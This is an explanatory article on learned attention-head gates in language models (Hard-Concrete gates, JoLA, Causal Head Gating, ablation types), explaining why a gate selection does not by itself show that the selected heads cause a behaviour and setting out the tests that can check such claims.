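# Do Learned Gates Select the Attention Heads That Matter? How to Check

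## Attention heads, interventions and learned gates

Attention-head gating is a family of techniques for selecting a small set of attention heads in a language model. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer of a transformer (the network design behind nearly all large language models) that move information between positions in a text. Researchers attach a learned gate, a trainable number between 0 and 1, to every head. They usually freeze the model's own weights, train the gates on examples of a task, and add a penalty for each gate that stays open. By the end of training, most gates have closed, and the heads whose gates are still open are the selected set.

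The training objective improves when the model predicts the right answers on one dataset with few gates open. It does not measure whether the selected heads cause the model's behaviour on the task, though many readers, and some of the people who build these methods, interpret the list that way. They may be right, but whether the heads matter beyond the training objective has to be tested separately.

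### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can access. In a model that predicts the next token, these are the current position and the ones before it. A softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, the output is close to a copy of that token's value vector. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found heads in translation models that put most of their weight on the neighbouring word, and others that link a verb to its object.

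A layer lays the outputs of its heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that vector by a matrix, the output projection. The result joins the running vector that passes from layer to layer, which researchers call the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the same computation as a sum over the $n$ heads of a layer:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i W_{O,i}$$

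Here $z_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $W_{O,i}$ is the slice of the output projection that multiplies it. Each head has its own block of coordinates before the projection, but afterward any coordinate can contain contributions from every head.

It is easy to write code that fails to isolate a single head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program that was supposed to switch off one head and found that it zeroed a head-sized block of the layer's output after the projection. That removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. To act on a single head, one has to change $z_i$ before the projection or, equivalently, change that head's term in the sum.

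### Interventions and ablations

An intervention changes a head's output while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the changed value. It can scale the output ($g z_i$), add a vector to it ($z_i + v$), or replace it.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a head's contribution to measure how much worse (or better) the model gets. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Resampled ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a way to do this that takes little compute, by shifting the stored outputs along a batch of 25 inputs so that each input receives another one's. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists further variants, but these three cover most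 published work on heads.

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different things. Suppose a head writes a large vector that is the same for every input, plus a small part that depends on the input. Zero ablation deletes both. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and deletes the variation, while resampling keeps the constant part and substitutes variation from another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation for this reason and because they keep the model nearer to its usual activations. As Huang notes, a head's output is never exactly zero in training, so some of the damage from zero ablation may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. However, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) settled on zero ablation after pilot runs in which mean ablation barely separated one group of heads from another.

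How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters seems to depend on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammar tests, ablating individual units (single coordinates, which are much smaller than heads). The damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.541 in GPT-2. This is because the average activation is close to zero in the first group, so the two methods do nearly the same thing, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. For heads, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads ranked highest for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered the score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap well within the variation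 between data samples. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

### From pruning to learned selection

Learned gates on heads grew out of pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting parts. Two papers from May 2019 shaped later work. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in an English-to-French translation model, without learned gates. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, only 8 of 96 heads changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for four of those eight, quality improved. Removing heads together did more harm. They could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance fell sharply. Voita and colleagues instead used training to choose which heads to remove. They multiplied each of 48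 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model by a gate and penalised open gates. The model lost 0.15 BLEU (a translation score from 0 to 100) with 38 heads removed. On film subtitles, it lost 0.25 BLEU with all but 4 heads removed.

Voita and colleagues also observed that the heads with recognisable functions were pruned last, and took this as direct confirmation of their importance. However, the encoder's weights kept training alongside the gates, and their paper shows that some functions moved to other heads as heads were removed. The surviving heads therefore belong to a network that had adapted to the pruning, and are weaker evidence about the original one. Most later methods avoid this problem by freezing the model.

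Ablating heads one at a time can miss how they interact. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, intervened on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect often differed from the sum of the two single effects. Testing every combination is infeasible because a model with 1,024 heads has more than $10^{72}$ different sets of 40. Gates turn this search into an ordinary training problem with one number per head.

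Researchers now use three versions, which differ in what happens to a head that the training does not select.

An output gate multiplies a head's output, so closing the gate removes the head. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fit one such gate per head on frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, for example, they train the gates to maximize the probability of the reference answers. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses the same kind of gate, but restricts it to fully on or fully off and also applies it to single neurons.

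An edit gate multiplies a trained change to the head's output, and closing it leaves the head exactly as it was. The example is JoLA, a method that Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, built to improve a model's performance from about 200 examples. Each head gets a scaling vector $m$ and an offset vector $v$, each with its own gate:

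$$z' = (1 + g_m m) \odot z + g_v v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. When both gates are 0, the formula reduces to $z' = z$ and the head works as before, so a closed edit gate doesn't show whether the model needs the head.

A patching mask is a learned on/off choice of heads whose outputs the experimenter replaces with their values from another run. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in small arithmetic problems. They ran the model on two problems with different values of x and trained a mask so that copying the selected outputs from the second run into the first would switch the answer to the second problem's. They also required that swapping plus for minus in the second run leave the first run's answer unchanged. Using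 90 training examples, they selected nine heads and one MLP from 1,640 candidates (1,600 heads and 40 MLPs, the feed-forward blocks that follow the heads in each layer). *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) uses the same method to look for heads that carry the name of an object in a box. Davies and colleagues mark a replaced component with a mask value of 0, whereas Yan and colleagues use 1.

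### Why the lists are short

All of these methods favour selecting few heads, for reasons that have little to do with causation. The first is to change fewer parameters. In Lai and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-3 8B, LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices, altered 0.826% of the parameters, while LoFiT, an earlier method that edits head outputs, altered 0.002%. The second is that fewer trainable parameters leave less room to memorise a few hundred examples, and Lai and colleagues report better results with their gates than with edits at every head. The third is readability. Yan and colleagues justify their cap on the number of components partly by arguing that people can interpret a small subset, and a person can indeed study ten heads but not 1,640.

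The length of the list is therefore largely the researcher's decision. Davies and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and kept the one that gave about ten components, because that was roughly the smallest number that did well on both of their criteria. That choice is sensible, but the result doesn't show that only ten components are involved.

### From a low loss to a causal claim

The selected components also depend on the loss. When Davies and colleagues dropped the plus-and-minus criterion and retrained, they again got ten components, but all ten were now MLPs, mostly in later layers. Only one component appeared in both lists. According to them, the weaker objective selects components that write the finished answer, whereas the full objective selects components that fetch the variable. Both masks met their training objectives. Someone who had seen only the first mask could easily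 have published it as the place where the model looks up variables.

Nam and colleagues, who call their gate scores causal, describe a related problem. An output gate can end up near 1 because closing it would hurt performance, or because closing it changes nothing and so the loss doesn't push it either way. To tell these cases apart, they train the gates under pressure both to open and to close, then check the scores by switching heads off. Lai and colleagues are less consistent. They interpret the heads that stay open as the ones that encode information relevant to the task, but they also speculate that some heads are easier to modify usefully than others. A head could be very easy to modify without having played any part in the task beforehand.

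An invented case makes the alternatives concrete. A team takes a model with 1,024 heads, the number that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives for the mid-sized model Pythia-2.8B. They attach an edit gate to each head and train on 200 multiple-choice quiz questions. Forty gates end up open, the model's quiz score rises, and the team announces that it has found the model's 40 "quiz heads". At least five explanations fit:

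1. The 40 heads really do contribute to answering quiz questions in the original model. This is what the team believes.
2. The list is partly noise. There are more than five gates for every training question, so some gates can lower the loss by fitting accidents of those 200 questions, and another 200 would have opened different ones.
3. The training made an arbitrary pick among redundant heads. If two heads carry the same information, the penalty discourages keeping both gates open, and the random start may decide which one survives. Ablation can miss such heads too: as Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out, removing either of two redundant components does little, while removing both does a lot.
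4. The gates found a shortcut. Perhaps the right answer in this dataset is C more often than chance, and the open gates sit on heads through which an edit can raise the probability of the letter C.
5. The 40 heads are convenient places to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a test of this kind for truthfulness: of 24 single heads drawn at random, five allowed a fitted edit that worked just as well as editing 16 heads. If the same share held in the invented model, more than 200 of its heads would do.

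The fifth explanation applies only to edit gates, because an output gate can only turn down what a head already writes. The other four also apply to output gates and patching masks, and different explanations can be true of different heads on the same list. A better quiz score doesn't show which explanation is true of a given head. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar point about MLP layers. A successful edit alone does not show that the edited place was necessary or the best one available, though researchers had often taken it as confirmation that they had found the right place. If the team only wants better quiz scores, accuracy on fresh questions is enough. The explanation matters if the team plans to delete the 40 heads to remove the ability, or to monitor them as a sign that the model is using it.

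## How a gate is trained to open or stay closed

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, moves each trainable number in small steps toward a lower loss. It can't train an on/off gate directly, because the gate can't change by a small amount. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this by making the gate random and training the probability that it is open. They used these gates to prune image classifiers while training the classifiers' weights. Voita and colleagues later put the same kind of gate on attention heads, as did Lai and colleagues in JoLA.

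### The Hard-Concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues call their random gate the Hard-Concrete distribution. Each gate has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. At every training step, the program draws a fresh gate value as follows:

1. Draw a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the noise.
2. Add $\log\alpha$ and squash the result with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1: $s = \text{sigmoid}\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$. The temperature $\beta$ is a fixed setting, 2/3 in their experiments. Lower temperatures push $s$ toward 0 or 1.
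3. Stretch the result to the range from -0.1 to 1.1: $\bar{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1$.
4. Clip it: values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

For a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$, which stretches to -0.057 and clips to 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a half-open gate, and a draw of 0.9 gives $s = 0.964$, which stretches to 1.057 and clips to 1. Without the stretch, the gate could get close to 0 but never reach it. Because $u$ doesn't depend on $\log\alpha$, a small change in $\log\alpha$ shifts $s$ smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust $\log\alpha$.

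The sparsity penalty needs the probability that the gate is not zero, and this has an exact formula. The clipped value is 0 whenever $s$ is at most 1/12, so

$$P(g \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha - \beta \log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right) = \text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha + 1.60)$$

For $\log\alpha = 0$, the probability that the gate is nonzero is 0.83. The gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%.

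The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of non-zero gates, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times that number. A gate at 0.05 counts as much as a gate at 1. Louizos and colleagues wanted this property because the more common penalty on absolute size (the $L_1$ penalty) also shrinks the values it keeps.

### What an open gate means

The meaning of an open gate is easiest to derive for a gate that is strictly on or off, which is the case that the Hard-Concrete gate imitates. Let the gate be open with probability $p$. Write $L_{\text{open}}$ for the expected training loss with this gate open and $L_{\text{closed}}$ for the expected loss with it closed, both averaged over the random states of all the other gates. The part of the objective that depends on $p$ is

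$$R(p) = p\,L_{\text{open}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{closed}} + \lambda p$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{dR}{dp} = L_{\text{open}} - L_{\text{closed}} + \lambda$$

Gradient descent raises $p$ when this gradient is negative, which happens when $L_{\text{closed}} - L_{\text{open}} > \lambda$. So the gate learns to open if doing so lowers the training loss, averaged over the states of the other gates, by more than $\lambda$. With a loss in nats per example and $\lambda = 0.01$, opening the gate has to raise the probability of the right answer by about 1% (as a geometric average over the training examples). The condition applies to one dataset and one loss, and it contains no term for what the head did before the gate was added.

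The averaging over other gates matters a lot when heads interact. Suppose two heads carry the same information. Opening either one alone lowers the loss by 0.10 nats, opening both lowers it by 0.11, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. If the first gate is open with probability $q$, the second head's average gain is $0.10 - 0.09q$, which drops below 0.02 once $q$ passes 0.89. Both gates start to open, but then the one with a slightly higher probability of being open causes the other to close, even though the other head would have lowered the loss just as much.

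The opposite case is two heads that help only together, with a gain of 0.10 when both are open and nothing when only one is. Each head's gain is then $0.10q$, where $q$ is the other gate's probability of being open. With the same $\lambda$, both gates open if their probabilities start above 0.2 and close if they start below it, so the starting value determines whether this pair appears on the list.

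The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on whether the program averages or sums the loss. Louizos and colleagues average the loss over $N$ training examples and choose penalties such as $0.1/N$. If another program sums the loss, the same $\lambda$ is $N$ times weaker relative to that loss.

### Where the Hard-Concrete gate departs from the rule

Louizos and colleagues describe their smoothed objective as a close surrogate for the on/off one. There are three differences to keep in mind.

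First, many draws leave the gate partly open, and the loss gradient for $\log\alpha$ comes from the slope of the loss at those in-between values, not from a comparison of fully open with fully closed. If half-opening a head raises the loss but fully opening it lowers it, the gradient can push the gate toward closed even though the head is useful. Draws that clip to 0 or 1 contribute no gradient from the loss.

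Second, the penalty depends on whether the gate is zero, while the loss depends on how large the gate is, and they change at different rates as $\log\alpha$ changes. This shifts the threshold even in the simplest case, where the loss falls linearly as the gate goes from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the total gain, from fully closed to fully open, that a head needs for its gate to open further. All values use the settings of Louizos and colleagues.

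| $\log\alpha$ | Probability of non-zero | Gate value with the noise removed | Average gate value | Gain needed to move further open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 | 2.9 $\lambda$ |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 $\lambda$ |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.18 $\lambda$ |

A gate that starts wide open can therefore stay open even when the gain is well below $\lambda$, while a gate that drifts shut early, perhaps because of a few unlucky batches, needs a gain of almost three times $\lambda$ to reopen. Fully open is better than fully closed only when the gain exceeds $\lambda$, but gradient descent follows the local slope and may never reach the better setting.

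The third difference is how researchers set the fixed value that replaces the random gate after training. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and use $1.2 \times \text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, clipped as before, so any gate whose probability of being non-zero is below about 0.31 becomes exactly 0. Lai and colleagues use the gate's average value, which can be small but is never exactly 0. The gate in the first row of the table is therefore closed under the first rule, but whether it counts as closed under the second depends on the cut-off.

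### Gates on edits: JoLA

JoLA applies these gates to trained changes. Each head's scaling vector $m$ and offset vector $v$ have separate Hard-Concrete gates, $g_m$ and $g_v$, so a head can end up with both edits, one of them or neither. Training fits the vectors and the gates together, by minimising

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \big[ P(g_m \neq 0) + P(g_v \neq 0) \big]$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the training answers. A head that uses both edits pays twice. On the project's web page, Lai and colleagues write the penalty with a single charge per head, for the probability that either edit is active. The two versions would favour different mixtures of edits, so anyone reproducing a selection should check which one the code uses. Their temperature is 0.33, half that of Louizos and colleagues. With the same stretch, about 62% of draws at $\log\alpha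 = 0$ would land exactly on 0 or 1, which is closer to a true switch.

After training, Lai and colleagues discard edits whose expected gate value falls below a small cut-off and fix the remaining gates at their expected values. The "open" heads in JoLA are therefore the ones that met this cut-off, and a report that lists them should state its value.

For an edit gate, $L_{\text{closed}}$ is the loss with the head working normally and $L_{\text{open}}$ is the loss with the head edited. Their difference is the value of the edit, so the gate can be closed on a head that the model relies on and open on one that it doesn't use. The opening condition therefore supports a narrower claim than the same web page's statement that training pushes most gates to zero "unless the head is genuinely useful".

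The vectors and the gates also affect each other's training. The gradient that reaches $v$ contains a factor $g_v$, so a head whose gate closes early nearly stops learning its edit and may never reach the gain that would have opened the gate. The gradient that reaches the gate from the prediction loss contains a factor $v$, so if the vectors start at zero, only the penalty acts on the gates at the first step, and it acts on all heads alike. In *JoLA*, the documentation of their software, Lai, Fraser and Titov also pass the trainer a "gate_scheduler" setting that the paper's description of the method leaves out. This setting belongs on the list of things to record, along with $\lambda$ and the starting values.

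### Why the size of an edit gate says little

The additive edit enters the model only as the product $g_v v$. A gate of 1 with a vector of length 2 produces exactly the same change as a gate of 0.1 with a vector of length 20:

$$g_v v = \frac{g_v}{c}\,(c\,v) \quad \text{for any } c \geq 1$$

The model's predictions and prediction loss are identical. Lai and colleagues do not penalize the length of the vectors, so their stated objective does not fix the scale. The same is true of $g_m m$.

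While the gates are still random, a longer vector can compensate less easily for a smaller gate. A gate with an average value of 0.06 is exactly zero in 80% of draws, and an edit that adds a very long vector in some draws and nothing in the rest usually raises the loss. But gates between that extreme and 1 can still be paired with long vectors. A head with a gate of 0.94 and an offset of length 0.5 receives a change of length 0.47, while a head with a gate of 0.3 and an offset of length 4 receives a change of length 1.2. The second change is more than twice as large, yet a ranking by gate value puts the second head far below the first. Weight decay, an optional part of many optimisers that shrinks trainable numbers a little at each step, would discourage long vectors, but the gate values would then partly reflect the decay setting.

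A gate of exactly zero is unambiguous, since no vector can compensate for it. For nonzero gates, the length of the applied change is more useful to report than the gate value, ideally after multiplying the change by the head's slice of the output projection, because that product is what reaches the residual stream. This length still doesn't measure the head's effect on behaviour, which requires closing the gate and measuring how much the behaviour changes.

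Output gates have no trained vector that can compensate for changes in the gate, but their values are also easy to misread. A head with a large output can matter more with its gate at 0.5 than a head with a small output does with its gate at 1.

### Causal Head Gating: two fits with opposite penalties

Causal Head Gating (CHG), a method from Nam and colleagues, gives each head an output gate $G$ and needs no random draws. It uses two opposite penalties to separate heads that are needed from heads whose gates never moved.

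Training has three stages. The first fits the gates using only the prediction loss. The second starts from that result and adds a small constant pull toward 1, which gives the gates $G^+$. The third also starts from the first stage's result but adds a pull toward 0, which gives $G^-$. Because both start from the same gates, differences between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should come from the pull rather than from unrelated training runs. Gates should stay open in both fits for heads that help and closed in both for heads that hurt. For heads that make no difference, they should be open in $G^+$ and closed in $G^-$.

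| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | no change |

These definitions come from the paper's table. In the running text, Nam and colleagues give irrelevance as $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$, with the two fits swapped. A head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ is clearly irrelevant. The table's formula gives it an irrelevance score of 0.90 and the text's formula gives 0.0025, so the table must be right.

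The documentation of a software package that accompanies the paper, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, also mixes up two labels. Its table describes interfering heads as low in the fit that pulls toward 0 and high in the fit that pulls toward 1, and irrelevant heads as low in both. This is the reverse of the paper, and it contradicts the method's logic, because a head that hurts performance should close even when the penalty pulls it open. A positive penalty weight also pulls gates toward 1 in the paper but toward 0 in the package. Anyone who uses the package should compute the labels directly from the two sets of gates and check a few heads by switching them off.

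The opening condition is different for CHG because its penalty acts on the number inside the gate's sigmoid. Suppose the loss falls linearly as the gate opens, by $B$ in total. With a pull of strength $|\lambda|$ toward 0, the gate settles where $B\,G(1-G) = |\lambda|$. Since $G(1-G)$ is never more than 1/4, a gate can stay open only if $B$ is at least $4|\lambda|$, and it then settles at 0.5 or higher. If $B$ is smaller, the gate moves toward 0. Nam and colleagues count facilitating heads using a cut-off of 0.5, which is a natural choice for this reason. The heads they call "irrelevant" include some that do reduce the loss, but by less than $4|\lambda|$. As with the other methods, $|\lambda|$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the loss. The paper sums the loss over the dataset, and the package's example weight of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing how the loss is scaled.

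Redundant heads also tend to get the label "irrelevant". If two heads can do the same job, the pull toward 0 can close either one with little loss in performance. That head then has a high $G^+$ and a low $G^-$, even though the model may use it all the time. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a head can look irrelevant in one run and facilitating in another, and they recommend fitting the gates several times. They also tested the labels by ablation, and the results went in the predicted directions.

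A variant called contrastive CHG trains one set of gates to keep performance on one dataset and destroy it on another, by subtracting the second dataset's loss from the first's. For example, both datasets might contain antonym tasks, with written instructions in the first and ten worked examples per prompt in the second. A gate then stays open if its head helps on the first dataset more than on the second, by enough to outweigh the penalty. A head that is essential to both can end up closed if closing it does more damage on the second.

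### A fixed number of open heads

Another approach doesn't use $\lambda$. The researcher chooses a number $K$, say 40, and gives each head a trainable score. On the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions, the program sets the gates of the $K$ highest-scoring heads to 1 and the rest to 0. On the backward pass, when the program computes gradients, it ignores the jump from 0 to 1 and passes the gate's gradient to the score as if the gate and the score were the same number. This shortcut is called the straight-through estimator.

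Every forward pass uses gates that are either fully open or fully closed, which avoids the half-open states of the Hard-Concrete gate. But the gradient is biased, as Louizos and colleagues point out, because it ignores the threshold. A closed gate's score is updated according to how opening the gate slightly would affect the loss. If adding 10% of a head's output raises the loss but adding all of it lowers the loss, the score moves in the wrong direction.

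Lai and colleagues compare JoLA with DSP, a pruning method that also selects a fixed number of heads but uses random noise and a smooth approximation of the top-$K$ choice. They attribute DSP's weaker results on small datasets to noisy gradients, which lead it to pick the wrong heads.

With a fixed $K$, the method opens the gates of the $K$ heads with the largest apparent gains, whatever the size of those gains. If $K$ is 40, it returns 40 heads whether 300 matter or none do.

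### How many gates open by chance

An invented case shows how easily the opening condition selects heads because of noise. A model has 1,024 heads, and none has any true effect on the task, meaning that opening any gate would leave the average loss over a very large dataset unchanged. On a single example, though, opening a gate moves the loss up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The researchers train the gates on 200 examples with $\lambda = 0.01$.

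The average change over 200 examples has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{200} = 0.021$ nats, about twice the size of the penalty. A gate opens if its average gain on these examples exceeds 0.01, which is 0.47 standard errors above zero. A normal variable exceeds that level with probability 0.319, so about 326 of the 1,024 gates open. The researchers would have a list that looks sparse, with two thirds of the heads removed, but every head on it would have been selected by chance.

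$\lambda$ must be about 3.1 standard errors, or 0.066, to reduce the expected number of false selections to one. But the gate on a head with a true gain of 0.05 nats, five times the original penalty, would then open only about 22% of the time. More data is the better remedy. With 2,000 examples and $\lambda$ still at 0.01, the expected number of false selections falls from 326 to about 70, and with 20,000 it is practically zero.

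Textbook rules for choosing the penalty don't solve this. Louizos and colleagues note that AIC and BIC, two criteria for comparing statistical models, amount to particular choices of $\lambda$. For an average loss over $N$ examples and one parameter per gate, $\lambda$ is $1/N$ for AIC and $\log N/(2N)$ for BIC, or 0.005 and 0.013 here. In the example, these penalties would keep about 417 and 273 heads. Neither criterion corrects for searching over 1,024 candidates.

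Fixing the number of heads doesn't help either. With $K = 40$, all 40 selected heads would be noise, and each would appear to lower the loss by at least about 0.037 nats, nearly four times the penalty that seemed reasonable at the start.

The example makes three simplifications. It assumes the errors are normal, which is reasonable for an average of 200 examples unless a few examples dominate the loss. It also tests each head separately. In practice the gates train together, so one accidental fit can remove the gain from another, and the real count could be well below 326. Finally, it treats the heads' errors as independent, but they are correlated because they all come from the same 200 examples. This correlation doesn't change the expected count, but it makes the actual count vary more between datasets.

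The third simplification is to leave out fitted edit vectors, which makes the example too optimistic for JoLA. An offset in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 coordinates per head, and training fits all of them to the same 200 examples that determine whether the gate opens. A classical approximation is that each useless free parameter, once fully fitted, lowers the total training loss by about half a nat. For 128 parameters and 200 examples, that is 0.32 nats per example, or 32 times the penalty. This figure is only a rough guide, because the approximation assumes far more examples than parameters and short training runs stop before the fit is complete. But it suggests that with a few hundred examples and long enough training, the edit gate on nearly any head could open just because the offset had memorised the examples.

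## What it can mean for a head to matter

A claim such as "these ten heads matter for clock arithmetic" can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own test. The same heads often pass one test and fail another. A team has to decide what it is claiming before it chooses a test, because if it runs several tests first, it can usually find some sense of "matter" that fits the results.

### Five claims and how to test them

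Suppose that a model answers 90% of held-out clock questions correctly, and that a team has selected ten of its heads.

The heads are necessary if removing them damages the behaviour. The test is to ablate all ten together and measure the score again. If it drops to 50%, the model depends on something these heads do, but the drop doesn't show what. The score would drop whether the heads add hours or merely keep the prompt in a form that later layers can use.

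The selected heads are sufficient if the behaviour survives when all the other heads are ablated. The MLPs normally stay in place, so a score of 85% would mean that ten heads are enough as long as the non-attention parts of the model are intact. A head can be sufficient without being necessary, because another head may be able to do the same job. If the job takes two heads working together, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

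Specificity means that the intervention affects the target task more than other tasks. The test repeats the ablation on control tasks and subtracts the largest drop in control-task score from the drop in target-task score. Losing 40 points on clock questions is weak evidence of specificity if the model also loses 38 points on capital cities. The result depends on which control tasks the team chose.

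Editability is how far a fitted change at the heads can shift the behaviour. To test it, the team fits the change on training questions and measures the gain on held-out ones. The team can claim that these heads are unusually editable only if it also fits edits elsewhere, as *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* did at random heads.

A head's output transfers to another prompt if it carries something that still works there. To test this, the team copies the head's output from a run on a source prompt that asks for addition into a run on a matched target prompt that asks for subtraction, then checks whether the model now gives the sum. The shift toward the sum has to be larger than the shift produced by a control source prompt that also asks for subtraction.

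Papers often report two weaker kinds of evidence alongside these. Decodability means that a simple classifier can read task information from a head's output, whether or not the model uses it. Repair means that restoring a head's normal output after an ablation undoes the damage in the same prompt.

### Which claim each kind of gate touches

| Learned selection | What training rewards | Claim it touches directly | Claims that need separate evidence |
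|---|---|---|---|
| Output gates | Right answers with few heads open | Sufficiency of the open heads, under a penalty and on the training data | Necessity, specificity, editability, transfer |
| Edit gates | Right answers after trained changes at few heads | Editability on the training data | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, transfer |
| Patching masks | A chosen answer when few heads take their values from another run | The effect of swapping in those values, for prompt pairs like the training pairs | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity, editability, transfer beyond those pairs and against controls |

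When some output gates end up partly open, a good score is only loose evidence that the selected heads are sufficient. A model that works with a head's gate at 0.4 may work less well with it at 1, so the team has to round the gates to 0 or 1 and measure the score again. Even if the score stays high, the selected heads may not be necessary, because a redundant head with a closed gate may compensate when someone ablates a selected one.

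Extra terms in the loss can make the gates select partly for specificity. Contrastive Causal Head Gating contrasts one dataset with another, and Davies and colleagues penalised masks that changed the answer when only the arithmetic sign differed. In both cases, the specificity is only relative to the one alternative included in the loss.

A patching mask comes closest to transfer, because training it already involves copying values between prompts. But the answer can switch whether the copied values carry the computation the team has in mind or only the source prompt's answer, wording or general context, and the loss is the same in each case.

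### Heads that pass three tests and fail the fourth

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied several of these tests to the same heads. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of short questions: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It used questions about facts as a control. To select heads without training gates, Quirke zeroed one head at a time at every token position, measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, and ranked heads by the damage to one family minus the largest damage to any other. The five highest-ranked heads formed a set.

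In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family (including the facts control), ablating the set mainly harmed the intended family. Simple classifiers could also identify a prompt's family from the sets' outputs, with accuracies from 0.76 to 0.93. However, random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, which makes the classifier result less informative.

In Qwen, ablating the five heads selected for clock arithmetic lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The worst-hit control family lost 0.486 nats. Quirke then removed the leading head, the first head of the first layer, and restored its normal output at either the prompt or the answer positions. Restoring it at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at answer positions. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes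 the question, but this result does not show that the head signals whether to add or subtract.

The transfer test contradicts this. Copying the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a matched time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats, but the increase was larger, 1.338 nats, in a control where the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target. The log-probability of wrong answers in the right format also rose. Quirke concludes that the copied output carries broad context from the source prompt, not the instruction to add.

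Other cases failed differently. In Mistral, restoring one head for date questions repaired all of the damage, but copying its output into another prompt changed the source answer by only 0.001 nats. In Llama, restoring a head for number comparison repaired 95% of the damage, but copying its output moved the source answer 0.21 nats in the wrong direction. Quirke lists eight cases in which restoring the prompt positions repaired most of the damage (six single heads and two sets of five), and none transferred cleanly.

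Specificity also depended on the measure. Ablating one Qwen head raised the loss by 0.258 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.088 on any other family, so the head looks specific to arithmetic. When Quirke counted complete answers instead, the same ablation changed 9.2% of the arithmetic answers from right to wrong, and 10.0% of the answers in the most affected control family, mostly clock questions.

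A failed transfer is only informative if the method could have detected a successful one. Quirke ran two positive controls:

- In Qwen, a known task vector, averaged from worked examples and added to the residual stream, raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. The same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite.
- Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One copy stored the choice of operation in a compact form in its residual stream, and there the intervention switched the answer in 94% of cases, against 33% for the best control. The other two copies formed no such compact state, so they couldn't test the method.

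The main test copies the output of an attention head in a large model against an explicit instruction, and neither control does this. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the models lack a portable "add" signal. Such a signal could be in the MLPs, in the residual stream or in several heads together. An attempt to steer two-step calculations in Qwen through the residual stream also failed, with no switched answers in 32 trials per direction. The 95% confidence interval for the switch rate has an upper limit of 10.9%, but the added vector barely affected the model in one direction for one of the two forms of calculation.

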